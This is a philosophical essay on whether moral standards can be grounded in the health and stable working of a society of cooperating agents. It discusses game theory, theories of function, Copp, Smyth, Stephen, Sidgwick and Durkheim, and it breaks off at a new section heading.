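# Whether morality can be grounded in the health and balance of a system of interacting agents

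## The claim and the concepts it rests on

The functional account of morality is the view that moral standards depend on what keeps a system of interacting agents working well. A system here is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, together with the rules and institutions that link them. Villages, professions and nations are examples, and perhaps humanity as a whole is too. Someone who holds this view would say that theft is wrong because a community works badly when its members cannot trust one another with their belongings.

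The philosopher David Braybrooke traced this idea from Thomas Aquinas through Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Rousseau to the contemporary theory of David Copp. Copp examines this history, with some surprise at his own inclusion, in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* He calls the shared idea the Functionalist Thesis. It holds that moral propositions are made true by facts about what enables people, given their nature and circumstances, to live together in thriving communities. Copp doubts that Aquinas fits so neatly, because for Aquinas the moral law binds us by God's authority and our highest good is knowledge of God. But the secular idea doesn't depend on Aquinas, and it is intuitively appealing. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, Copp (1997) describes the intuition that morality's job is to make society possible by securing the cooperation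 and coordination that societies need to exist and to cope with their problems.

In its strongest plain form, the claim is that a moral standard binds the members of a system because life under that standard keeps the system working well, and that it would bind them even if every one of them rejected it. The main rival is the preference view, on which what is right depends finally on what individuals want, or would want if informed. The two agree about most ordinary cases, and both give weight to what people want. They disagree about which thing explains the other. On the preference view, a well-run society matters because people want to live in one. On the functional account, people's wants matter to the extent that meeting them is part of a society's working well, or helps it to do so. (How much of people's good belongs in "working well" from the start is something on which versions of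 the account differ, and a lot hangs on it.)

Copp imagines a society whose members firmly accept a code that prohibits birth control, although a code that permitted it would serve the society's needs better. On his theory the permissive code is the justified one, whatever the members think. The example distinguishes his functional account from a simple preference view, but not clearly from one that counts only informed wants. A defender of that view can reply that the members would change their minds if they understood how the prohibition harms them. Distinguishing the two would require a case in which people know all the relevant facts and still want something that would weaken their society.

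### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and nearly all of that vocabulary comes from one game, the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker then came up with the story that made it famous. Two bank robbers sit in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

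In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod presents the same game with payoffs in dollars. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | Ann $3, Ben $3 | Ann $0, Ben $5 |
| Ann defects | Ann $5, Ben $0 | Ann $1, Ben $1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She does better to defect either way, and so does Ben, so both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. The same holds for any four payoffs where exploiting the other player beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats being the only one to cooperate.

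A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. Welfare is how well the agent's life goes. The dollars in the table roughly represent welfare, but Ann's preferences need not follow them. If she cares more about Ben than about money, she may rank the outcomes differently, and then she may face no dilemma. But unselfish people can still face one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the members of a group may rationally pursue any goals and all achieve less than they would have otherwise. For example, two famine charities devoted to different countries can waste their funds outbidding each other for advertising.

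A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Each is better off keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, and both would be better off if neither had any.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no agent gains by departing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from $1 to nothing. Mutual cooperation is not, since a player who switches alone climbs from $3 to $5. The word sounds like praise, and it shouldn't. Anyone who hopes to ground morality in social balance has to deal with the fact that the only balanced outcome here is one that both players would pay to leave. (Repeated play can make cooperation stable as well.)

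A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both players gain $2. Moving to mutual cooperation from the outcome in which Ben has $5 and Ann has nothing is not, because Ben loses $2, even though the total rises from $5 to $6. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. If "working well" meant only that no Pareto improvements remain, the two outcomes in which one player takes everything would therefore qualify, just as mutual cooperation does. Defenders of the functional account need to say what else "working well" requires.

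The prisoner's dilemma shows why a group of agents might need rules, and the philosopher David Gauthier and others thought it revealed something about the nature of morality. But I don't think it favours the functional account over the preference view.

Someone who puts preferences first can justify a rule of cooperation by the fact alone that both players prefer $3 to $1. It also matters whose cooperation counts, because in Tucker's story the cooperators are robbers whose success is everyone else's loss. Whether their silence keeps "the system" working depends on whether the system is the gang or the town.

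### Four theses about morality and cooperation

People who say that morality is about cooperation may mean any of four things:

1. Morality arose because it helped groups cooperate.
2. Facts about cooperation make moral statements true.
3. An act is right because it serves the system.
4. Serving the system is a useful rule of thumb for working out what is right.

We call these the origin thesis, the truth thesis, the right-making thesis and the rule of thumb. Only the truth and right-making theses are about grounding, meaning what makes a moral claim true or a standard binding, not what caused people to accept it.

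The origin thesis is a scientific claim. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) treat morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life, a theory they tested in 60 societies. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, the philosophers Sterelny and Fraser (2017) describe two ways such solutions could have taken hold. First, people choose partners with good reputations, and the most reliable way to look good is often to be good. Second, once social life became too complex for people to settle property, family duties and the division of labour case by case, shared expectations became norms.

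Even if this history is correct, it doesn't follow that the norms are true, and plenty of sceptics accept a similar history. They argue that evolution would have given us moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts, so the facts explain nothing and we have no reason to believe in them. Sober (1998), in *Evolution and ethics*, notes that writers have used evolution both to argue that ethics is an illusion and to justify particular norms, and that nobody can consistently do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes between the scientist's question about where morality came from and the philosopher's question about what justifies it.

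The question of which practices count as moral is easily confused with the question of what makes them right. In *Morality as Cooperation*, Curry writes that the solutions humans employ to problems of cooperation "constitute 'morality'". Anthropologists can test this as a hypothesis about which practices the word covers. If it also means that those practices are right because they solve such problems, it needs a further argument, since surveys of societies cannot establish that.

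Sterelny and Fraser offer an argument for the truth thesis. On their view, moral truths are maxims that belong to near-optimal packages of norms. A good package is one that would, if people adopted it, produce large gains from cooperation and share them out well enough to last. Which packages do this doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They identify moral truth with these facts because, they argue, moral thinking evolved partly to track them. The origin thesis is therefore a premise of their argument, but the argument also needs a second premise, roughly that moral judgements are about whatever the capacity for making them evolved to track. A sceptic can accept this evolutionary history and reject the second premise.

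They also claim only a partial vindication, because moral norms may have had other uses, such as marking insiders from outsiders, and people's moral beliefs track the facts about cooperation badly in places. They compare these beliefs to ancient astronomy, which got the structure of the heavens wrong but still helped people navigate and tell the time.

The right-making thesis is about acts, and it can give different verdicts from the truth thesis. Suppose a clerk secretly takes money from a fund that nobody will miss and uses it to keep a vital bus route running. If an act is right because it serves the system, and this theft does, then the theft was right. But Copp links moral truth to whole codes, so theft is wrong if the code that would best serve the society prohibits it. Unless that code makes an exception for such cases, the clerk acted wrongly. A philosopher can also accept the right-making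 thesis without the truth thesis, since someone who denies that there are robust moral facts can still approve of acts because they serve the system.

The rule of thumb is the most modest of the four. A utilitarian, who thinks that only welfare matters in the end, can accept it, because what holds a society together usually makes its members better off. Where it doesn't, the utilitarian can put welfare first. Sterelny and Fraser make a stronger claim, although they call the ideal norms "robust decision heuristics". By this they mean that the norms give people decent results across a wide range of choices, and they still hold that facts about cooperation make moral claims true.

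The theses differ in what they imply about a possible world that Copp considers, where people's thriving does not depend on the rules that hold in ours. In such a world, for example, communities might do best under a code that permits torture. Someone who accepts only the origin thesis will expect different moral beliefs there, but need not take a view on whether torture is wrong there. Someone who accepts the truth thesis must say that the prohibition on torture is not a moral truth in that world. On the right-making thesis, an act of torture there is right whenever it serves the system. For someone who uses cooperation only as a rule of thumb, torture may be as wrong there as it is here, and the rule of thumb just fails in that world. Braybrooke replies that the inhabitants would have to be very different from actual human beings. That makes the case remote, but a claim about grounding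 still has implications for remote cases, and its defenders should be willing to accept them.

### Moral functionalism

The functional account has a similar name to moral functionalism, a thesis about the meanings of moral words that Jackson and Pettit (2023) defend in *Moral Functionalism*. Moral functionalism takes its name from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a word like "pain" gets its meaning from its role in our everyday theory of the mind. Jackson and Pettit argue that "right" likewise gets its meaning from its role in folk morality, our everyday beliefs about ethics.

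Folk morality, as they describe it, has clauses of three kinds. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones: killing is typically wrong. Internal role clauses connect moral notions with each other: what is best is always at least permissible. Output clauses connect moral belief with behaviour: people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Now write all of the clauses as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable, to get T(x₁, …, xₙ). Then, with xᵢ in the place where "right" stood,

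y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ).

To be right is to have whatever property fills the "right" role. Because folk morality contains mistakes and inconsistencies, Jackson and Pettit want the definition to use the improved version of it people would reach after reflection.

Moral functionalism does not specify which property fills the role. It could be maximizing happiness, and Jackson and Pettit say that if utilitarians could answer all the famous objections, they would have won the argument. It could be keeping a system of agents in working order, in which case moral functionalism and the functional account would both be true. A moral functionalist may also conclude that no property fills the role.

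Jackson and Pettit do give cooperation a role, since they think moral language evolved from the need to adjudicate between competing interests in communities. They cite Samuel Alexander, who wrote in the 1890s of an "equilibrium" between such interests. They add that talking in moral terms makes things go better, which would be a strange accident unless the terms picked out properties worth promoting. This supports the functional account only weakly, because making things go better for people need not make their system last longer, and a system can last even when things are not going well for the people in it.

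### Three test societies

Critics test utilitarianism by asking what it implies about punishing the innocent. If Jackson and Pettit are right about how ethical argument works, the functional account has to be tested in the same way, and three imaginary societies serve as the test cases here.

In the caste society, birth determines each person's work, rank and choice of spouse, and the upper castes own the land that the lower castes farm. Members of every caste accept the arrangement, and it has lasted for centuries without revolt.

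In the happy society, people are kind to one another and content with their lives, but their way of living is using up the soil and water it depends on. They know their society will collapse within three generations, and none of them wants to change how they live.

The sacrifice society has been peaceful and prosperous for a thousand years, with no sign that this will end. In each generation, officials force a few people to work in poisonous mines that kill them young. Without the metal from those mines, the society would fall apart.

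## What it means for morality to have a function

The claim that the function of morality is cooperation can mean that cooperation is why morality exists, what morality achieves today, or what morality is supposed to achieve. Philosophers of biology have for decades drawn these distinctions about organs such as hearts and kidneys. The same distinctions apply to moral rules, such as the rule that people should keep their promises.

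### Four ways to understand "function"

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright used this kind of difference to define a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with re-orienting the debate. Ruth Millikan later developed a version in terms of copying. As Sinclair (2012) explains it in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, the function of a type of thing is what past examples of it did that accounts for the type's survival and spread. They need only have done it often enough to explain why the type is still around. In Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions*, even a badly formed device can have a function that it is unable to perform.

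This selected-effect account applies to customs as well as organs. Cain (2019), in *What is the Function of Morality?*, imagines a hunter who copies a neighbour's way of skinning small game, gets it slightly wrong, and wastes less meat as a result. Others copy the hunter, and the technique spreads because of this benefit. Promise-keeping may have spread in the same way, if villagers who kept their word could lend tools and plan hunts together and others imitated them for that reason. Its function would then be to let people rely on one another. If creditors instead spread the rule to get their money back, its function is debt collection, whatever other good it does.

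Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denies that a function explains why a natural thing is there. He imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is its function, but it isn't there because it tells the time. On his account, to state a part's function is to state what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. More exactly:

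x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to an explanation A of how s manages to do G, if and only if x can do F in s, and A adequately explains how s does G partly by citing x's capacity to do F.

The function therefore depends on which capacity we want to explain. If we are explaining how a town trades on credit, the function of promise-keeping is to let sellers hand over goods before they receive payment, but if we are explaining how a gang robs banks, it is to stop members from informing on each other. Cummins thinks some explanations are more worthwhile than others, chiefly those that show how simple parts combine to produce a sophisticated capacity, but that is a point about science and gives us no reason to prefer the town to the gang.

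A more recent proposal ties function to how a system maintains itself. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, say that a trait has a function when it helps maintain a system's organisation, that organisation helps produce and maintain the trait, and different parts of the system contribute in different ways. A heart has a function because it helps keep alive the body that sustains it. A candle flame also sustains itself, but it has no distinct parts with different jobs, so nothing in it has a function. Promise-keeping has an organisational function if it helps hold a society together and the society keeps the practice alive by teaching it to children and shunning people who break their word.

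In *Moral Action as Cheater Suppression in Human Superorganisms*, Aunger (2017) lists twelve functions that a large human group needs in order to survive, including production, storage, enforcement and reproduction. He argues that moral obligations arise when people default on their contributions to these functions.

These accounts can disagree about the same rule. Suppose priests taught promise-keeping as a way to please a god, parents passed it on for that reason alone, and a system of credit happened to grow up around it. On the selected-effect account, supporting credit is not the rule's function. On Cummins's account it is, relative to an explanation of how the society trades. It is also the rule's function on the organisational account, if credit helps sustain the society and the society sustains the rule. If an occupying army instead enforces every promise in a town, the rule may still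 have a function in the town's trade on Cummins's account, but it has no organisational function there because the town doesn't sustain it.

"Function" also has a normative sense, in which a thing's function is what it is supposed to do. Smyth (2016), in *The function of morality*, follows Copp in separating this sense from claims about a thing's history or typical effects. The functional account needs the normative sense because it holds that moral standards bind people. But "supposed to" need not imply a duty. A thumbscrew that doesn't hurt is defective, but nobody has a duty to repair it. So even if promise-keeping has the function of maintaining a society, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to keep a promise. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that the society is worth maintaining, or that moral claims are fundamentally claims about how to maintain it.

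### The evidence that morality serves cooperation

Sinclair applies the selected-effect account to moral judgement. He thinks the judgement that breaking promises is wrong has the function of producing a stable pattern in which nobody breaks them, everyone disapproves of breaking them, and everyone disapproves of people who don't disapprove. He concedes that this account fits fairness better than it fits courage or self-respect. One of his replies is that different judgements might serve a common end in different ways, as the players in a football team do.

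The largest body of evidence on what people treat as a moral matter comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested a theory which predicts that people will consider seven kinds of cooperative behaviour good wherever they occur: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They used a sample of 60 societies drawn by the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographic writing, with one society from each of 60 cultural areas. They gathered passages about ethics from more than 600 sources and coded by hand whether these treated the seven behaviours as good or bad.

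They found 962 such judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. Most of the seven behaviours turned up in most societies, and about equally often in every region. The one judgement that wasn't favourable came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Even this might be a clash between two of the theory's categories, since bravery is one of the seven.

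That result is impressive, but it answers only half of the question. The researchers looked for seven cooperative behaviours and asked whether people approved of them. They did not ask how much of everything those people considered moral was cooperative. A society could have had a hundred rules about food and sex without changing the figure of 961 out of 962. Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. If no ethnographer mentioned that a people valued fair division, the people may not have valued it, or the ethnographers may not have asked about it.

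*Moral Universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the study to 256 societies, using a program to count words associated with each of the seven behaviours in accounts of morality from the archive's other 196 societies. The program's results were checked against the earlier coding by hand. Most of the seven again appeared in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. This makes it much less likely that the first result was an accident of which societies were in the sample. But the new accounts come from the same archive, with whatever blind spots its ethnographers had, and a word count is a crude measure of what a people approves of. It can show that an account of their ethics often mentions property, but not which claims to property they respect.

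Neither study measured what the rules do. To show that promise-keeping has a function in Cummins's sense, or an organisational one, researchers would need to know what happens to a society's cooperation when the rule weakens. To show that it has a selected effect, they would need to know why it spread. General approval is some evidence for both, because people tend to approve of what helps them, but people can have other reasons to praise cooperation. Morton (1996), in *The disunity of the moral*, accepts that people have moral codes so that they can get along, but denies that morality has any deep unity. On his account, each of us gains by cooperating, by seeming to cooperate while others really do, and by spotting those who only seem to. These aims conflict, and Morton thinks people aren't clever enough to work out the best compromise. If he is right about the aims, a cheat has as much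 reason as anyone to praise promise-keeping in public.

The studies also don't show which rules are right. "Deferring to superiors" is on the list of seven, and deference can prevent fights. But lower castes who defer to the landowners in the caste society are also deferring to superiors, and everyone there approves. If universal approval of deference were enough to justify it, the caste society would be justified without further argument.

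### Does an ancient function carry over?

Suppose that morality did spread among our ancestors because it helped them to cooperate. Smyth grants this and asks what it tells us about morality now. His argument has two premises about functions in general and two about morality:

1. Nothing performs a function all by itself. There are always conditions in the surrounding system, which Smyth calls enabling conditions, that must hold for it to do so.
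2. An ancient function is therefore good evidence of a present one only if the enabling conditions that held when the thing developed hold today and have held in the recent past.
3. According to the standard evolutionary accounts, morality developed in small, isolated groups of 50 to 150 people, in which food was scarce and a selfish member could ruin everyone.
4. Modern Western societies are not like that.

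He concludes that the evolutionary accounts give us little evidence about what morality's function is today.

Polar bears illustrate the second premise. White fur hides a bear because its surroundings are white, and the bear has white fur because its ancestors' surroundings were white too. Since the same condition explains both facts, we can infer the fur's present function from its past. Suppose people move the bears to the Amazon and their descendants are still white after a thousand generations. Something other than camouflage must have preserved the white fur. Past and present conditions need not match in every respect. White fur would still hide a bear in a warm place that had been painted white, because only the colour of the surroundings matters for hiding.

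Smyth turns to the models themselves for the premises about morality. One comes from Philip Kitcher, who thinks ethics began as a remedy for failures of altruism. In his model, some agents always cooperate but refuse to deal with anyone who has ever cheated them, and others cheat whoever will deal with them. Cheats run out of partners in a small group with little migration, but keep finding new ones in a large population. Smyth adds that Axelrod's models require the chance of meeting again to be at least 0.5, and in some cases as high as 0.994. Richard Joyce's explanation is instead that moral feelings stop people from giving up large future gains for small immediate ones. Smyth replies that this matters most when a lost gain could mean starvation, as it could for our ancestors. The average European today has about 50 times their resources, and modern markets can even turn selfishness to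 public benefit.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Cooperation between two people depends on the chance that they will deal with each other again, and a large population needn't make that chance small. Someone in a city of ten million still sees the same relatives, colleagues and neighbours every week, and makes most of their promises to those people. Smyth's argument is stronger for strangers, though credit records and online reviews give even strangers a reputation to lose.

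Something can also keep working in conditions where it could not have arisen. A stone arch, for example, needs scaffolding only during construction. Smyth's test is whether we could reasonably expect morality to arise and persist in a society like ours, but requiring that it could arise there may be too strict. Large societies might be unable to produce a morality from nothing but still depend on the one they inherited.

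Smyth considers a related objection, that modern life is safe and prosperous because morality made it so. Even then, he says, morality may no longer be needed to keep it that way, because governments catch and punish free riders and industry has made people rich. Morality could be a leftover, or a safeguard that would act only if the old dangers returned, and neither is what people mean when they say that its function is to promote cooperation. It could also have picked up a new function, just as the resin that protected some plants from herbivores became a reward for pollinators. Smyth cites findings by Timothy Ryan that politicians who reject compromise in the language of right and wrong are more likely to win elections. If so, moral language may persist in politics partly because it divides people. Smyth doesn't commit himself to this, and it would be a large conclusion to draw from elections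 alone.

He claims only that morality's distant past is poor evidence that it has a cooperative function, not that it lacks one, and he recommends looking at recent history instead. This matters for Sterelny and Fraser, who rely on the claim that moral thinking evolved partly to track facts about cooperation. They need some reason to believe that it still tracks those facts in societies of millions. The argument doesn't affect a theory like Copp's, which concerns what code would serve a society's needs now and doesn't infer morality's function from its distant past.

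### Did moral judgement make any difference?

Cain accepts the selected-effect account but argues that moral judgement may not have met its conditions even in the distant past. He disputes the view of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that human morality emerged in two stages. In the first, some 400,000 to 500,000 years ago, competition for food forced early humans to forage in pairs, and partners came to feel sympathy for each other and to expect fair treatment. In the second, from about 150,000 years ago, people in larger cultural groups extended these attitudes to members they didn't know and developed norms for everyone.

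Cain points out that morality has the function of supporting cooperation only if moral judgement made people cooperate better than they would have otherwise. But in Tomasello's own account, partners needed each other. Someone who secretly ate the rabbit from a shared trap would end up with a weak partner, or with none. People already had a self-interested reason to share, so a moral sense would have been redundant.

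Joyce answers that people are weak-willed, and that guilt keeps them doing what is prudent when they otherwise might not. Cain doubts that guilt is strong enough, because people often do what they believe is wrong and are good at finding excuses. He also cites an experiment in which Bateson and colleagues put a notice above an honesty box for tea and coffee in a university common room. The notice showed flowers in some weeks and a pair of eyes in others, and people paid considerably more in the weeks with the eyes. Cain takes this to mean that they paid to protect their reputations and not for the public good.

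Perhaps they did, but a reputation for taking coffee without paying is worth avoiding only because people think badly of those who do it. Moral judgement could support cooperation mainly through its effect on the people being judged, as Sinclair's account implies, even if it rarely restrains the person who makes it. Cain would have to show that our ancestors' disapproval was strategic too, which his examples don't do.

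His second objection is that conventions could have served the function of moral judgement. He says he queues like a Briton in countries where nobody else does, and stands on the right of escalators everywhere because he learned to on the London Underground. If habits are this strong, a convention of helping the unfortunate would be enough, without any judgement that helping is good. However, standing on the right takes almost no effort. Repaying a large debt to someone who can't force you to pay is much harder, and people might need more than habit in cases like that.

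If Cain is right, the human capacity for moral judgement lacks a cooperative function, but promise-keeping could still have one, whether people keep their promises from duty, habit or fear of gossip. The functional account is mainly about which standards keep a society working, so it can survive his argument better than Tomasello's theory can. Cain leaves open three responses: finding an account of function that doesn't depend on evolution, finding a function other than cooperation, or giving up the idea that morality has a function. Defenders of the functional account can take the first.

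### Purity rules and harmful customs

Many moral rules seem to have little to do with cooperation. Aunger observes that people condemn theft and treason but also public nudity and eating meat, and that punishing all of these doesn't obviously help anyone cooperate. He answers that each violates an implicit obligation to obey social rules. This is too easy, because any rule would then serve cooperation simply by being a rule.

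Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023), in *Moral Disciplining*, have a better explanation of why so many societies condemn drinking, gluttony, masturbation, immodest dress and wild dancing, which often harm nobody. Psychologists commonly attribute such rules to disgust or a separate concern with purity, but Fitouchi and his colleagues argue that the rules are about self-control. Cooperation brings benefits in the long run but requires people to resist temptation now, so people who see a neighbour give in to every appetite expect the neighbour to cheat, fight or commit adultery. People condemn indulgence because they believe it leads to such behaviour, and they value fasting and regular prayer as training in keeping commitments.

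This hypothesis explains a good deal, including why drunkenness attracts more blame than other unhealthy habits. It works less well for a rule such as a ban on pork in a society that permits beef, since resisting one takes no more self-control than resisting the other. It could also become impossible to refute, because with enough ingenuity one could connect almost any rule to self-control. The hypothesis is most convincing where researchers can check whether the people who condemn a pleasure also expect those who enjoy it to be unreliable.

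The theory also concerns what people believe about these pleasures, and those beliefs may be false. If dancing doesn't make anyone less trustworthy, we can explain why a society banned it, but the ban doesn't help people cooperate. A functionalist can call such a ban a mistake, as Copp does with his imagined society that prohibits birth control. The case is harder for a functionalist if the belief is true. Suppose that banning dancing really did make people slightly more reliable, without making the society less stable. Many people would still think it wrong to punish someone for dancing alone at home, and a functionalist would need some reason to agree with them.

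Harmful customs raise the same problem in a worse form. For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which crippled them. Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that the custom persisted because a family that stopped while others continued risked having a daughter nobody would marry. If that is why families kept copying one another, then on the selected-effect account the function of footbinding was to secure a marriage. On Cummins's account, it had the same function relative to an explanation of how families arranged marriages. It also had an organisational function if it helped to maintain the society rather than only surviving within it, and a defender could point out that marriage alliances helped to hold the society together.

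None of this makes footbinding right, and defenders of the functional account don't have to say it does. They can reply that Chinese society could arrange marriages without footbinding, and later did, so a code that prohibited it would have served the society better. But that reply depends on a standard for comparing two ways of life that both keep a society going, and no account of function supplies one.

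## The health of a society as the standard of right

A doctor can say that one living patient is healthier than another, and some writers have hoped to compare societies in the same way. Footbinding would then be wrong because it left a society less healthy than it could have been. Leslie Stephen argued at length for this standard in *The Science of Ethics* (1882). He had been a utilitarian and a disciple of John Stuart Mill, but reading Darwin and Herbert Spencer convinced him that the theory needed rebuilding. He proposed judging moral rules by whether they serve the health of a society, which he calls the social organism, rather than by whether they produce happiness.

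### Stephen's argument

Stephen compares institutions to organs. An army's job is to fight for a nation, and we can work out from that job what discipline its soldiers need. But a whole society isn't an organ of anything larger, so it has no job beyond keeping itself going. Its armies and courts rest on what he calls the social tissue, meaning the people and the habits and instincts they share. Some of those habits, such as trusting one another, are essential to the society even though an individual could live without them. Stephen concludes that the moral law describes, at least approximately, some of the habits a society needs. It therefore applies to everyone, not just to people in particular roles such as lawyers or soldiers. Parliament can make lying a crime, but it can't decide whether lying is wicked, just as it can't make drunkenness healthy by passing a law.

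So far this is mainly an account of where morality comes from. Efficient societies tend to survive, so a society that has survived probably has most of the habits it needs. Stephen says this causes our moral feelings but need not be anyone's reason for acting. A mother's love is a virtue because every society depends on it, but she doesn't love her children for the sake of society. To reach a standard of right, he has to show that health is a better test than happiness.

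He argues for this by asking what is wrong with murder. A simple utilitarian calculation weighs the victim's pain against the murderer's pleasure, but the difference seems far too weak a reason to condemn murder as strongly as we do. The utilitarian therefore adds the alarm that murder causes. But how alarmed people are depends on how safe they expected to be. Where there are no police and men fight out their own quarrels, a killing can't destroy a sense of security that nobody has, and the killer may even be doing a job that courts will later take over. The calculation gives the right answer only if we assume a settled society and people with the character to live in it.

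Moral reform also changes people's characters, and people with different characters enjoy different things. Stephen therefore thinks we can't compare a society before and after a reform by the happiness it produces, but we can ask whether it is in good working order in each case. He argues similarly that "Be healthy" is better advice than "Get as much pleasure as you can", because some pains are signs of disease and others are part of a cure. Evolution has made pleasant things roughly wholesome, so someone who follows the better advice will usually be happy too.

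The two standards mostly agree, but Stephen's puts more of the burden of proof on the reformer. If couples can't divorce, some husbands and wives suffer, and a utilitarian will count that as a reason to allow divorce. Stephen agrees, but he wants the reformer to show also that easier divorce wouldn't weaken family life in general and leave the society less efficient. A defender of footbinding in 1800 could have demanded the same kind of proof, and no reformer could have provided it.

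Stephen also concedes that happiness matters a good deal. He says that people always improve morality by noticing which rules make them miserable, and that we could not reasonably want the race to survive if survival meant endless misery. If so, a society's health is worth having at least partly because of the happiness that comes with it. That makes his theory less of a rival to utilitarianism than it first appears. He might reasonably regard health as a better measure of what utilitarians care about, but then he has to show that the measure is accurate.

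### Objections from Sidgwick and the Spectator

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, denied that it does. He answered Stephen in a later edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, a book Stephen admired. He takes "health" to mean whatever state tends to preserve a society under the conditions it faces or can expect to face. He takes "efficiency" to mean the same, since the only work Stephen gives the social organism is living.

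Sidgwick's main objection is that one society may be far happier than another that is equally likely to last. Many of the pleasures that educated people value most, such as those of art, do nothing to preserve individuals or societies, and much of morality is about preventing pains that threaten nobody's survival. He accepts that preserving society is the most indispensable function of morality, and that it may have been almost the only one in early times, when communities struggled to survive. But once a society is secure, he sees no reason to spend all our effort making it more secure instead of improving life in it.

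Stephen could reply that the unhappier society must be the less healthy one, because he thinks pain is a sign that an organism has departed from its normal balance. This might be true of hunger or fear, but it is hard to believe of toothache, since a nation without dentists could last as long as one with them. Evolution gives us some reason to expect that what hurts people often endangers them, but Sidgwick needs only a few exceptions to support his objection, and they are easy to find.

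Sidgwick also denies that health is the more scientific standard. Stephen had dismissed the sociology of his day as "a collection of unverified guesses and vague generalisations", and if we have only guesses about what preserves societies, we can't measure social health any better than we can measure happiness. Sociologists know more now, but researchers have also learned more about happiness. They can at least ask people how happy they are, and there is no equivalent way to measure the health of a society.

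Sidgwick thought that replacing preservation with "development" as the standard doesn't help. If development means becoming better at surviving, it is the same standard with an added assumption that societies tend to improve. If it means becoming more complex, as a follower of Spencer might say, someone has to show that complexity makes people happier, and Sidgwick thought nobody had tried.

The Spectator's review, *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"* (1882), raised a different problem. If moral qualities are means to a society's health, then "health" can't include those qualities without making the explanation circular. It has to mean something like cohesion, the ability to hold together under attack. The reviewer objects that Stephen then explains the better known by the less known, because we know much more about right and wrong than about what makes societies cohere. The reviewer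 adds that we judge whether a society is healthy partly by how far its members respect the moral law.

That isn't always a mistake. People knew water long before they knew any chemistry, and chemistry still explains what water is. Stephen can likewise say that facts about social vitality make moral claims true, even if people find out about morality in other ways. But if our moral beliefs are better founded than our beliefs about vitality, we can't often use vitality to correct them, and a standard of right should let us correct mistakes.

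The reviewer adds that people sometimes value moral qualities above the social cohesion those qualities are supposed to serve. A bird that understood why speed helped its species would stop caring about speed if it began to endanger the species, but people don't treat honesty or justice that way. In a second notice a week later, The Spectator used the example of Socrates, whose moral teaching threatened to weaken the society he lived in. By Stephen's standard, Socrates could defend himself only by predicting that a stronger society would emerge after the old one collapsed, and no ordinary person could be sure of that. Stephen might answer that Socrates could be right without being able to prove it. But if Greek society had collapsed without a stronger one following, Stephen would have to say that Socrates was wrong, which many people would find hard to accept.

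### Durkheim and the trouble with normality

One way to make social health measurable is to define it by something researchers can count. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895, translated in 1982), the sociologist Émile Durkheim divided social facts into normal and pathological ones. Normal facts are those found in most societies of the same type at the same stage of development. According to the textbook *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, he treated them as healthy because widespread practices would hardly exist and persist for so long unless they were beneficial on the whole. He thought that in times of transition, when a practice may be a leftover, sociologists should also find the conditions that originally produced it and check whether they still hold. This check is close to Smyth's test for whether an ancient function carries over.

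Durkheim applied the distinction to crime. Every society has crime, and in France it had risen by nearly 300 per cent since the start of the nineteenth century. He concluded, knowing it would sound perverse, that crime is normal as long as it stays below a certain level for each type of society, and that only an excess is morbid. He called it childish to accuse him of justifying crime, and he was right, because a burglary can be wrong even in a society with a healthy rate of burglary. But it follows that knowing what is healthy for a society doesn't tell us whether a particular act is right.

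The bigger difficulty is that a common practice may be bad. If Mackie is right, footbinding lasted because any family that stopped alone would have been worse off, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma persists for a similar reason. Everyone can therefore be stuck with a practice that benefits nobody. Durkheim's check on past conditions doesn't solve this, because the conditions that trap people now may be the same ones that trapped earlier generations.

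### Four definitions of health

A follower of Stephen could mean at least four things by "health", and each has some claim to the word.

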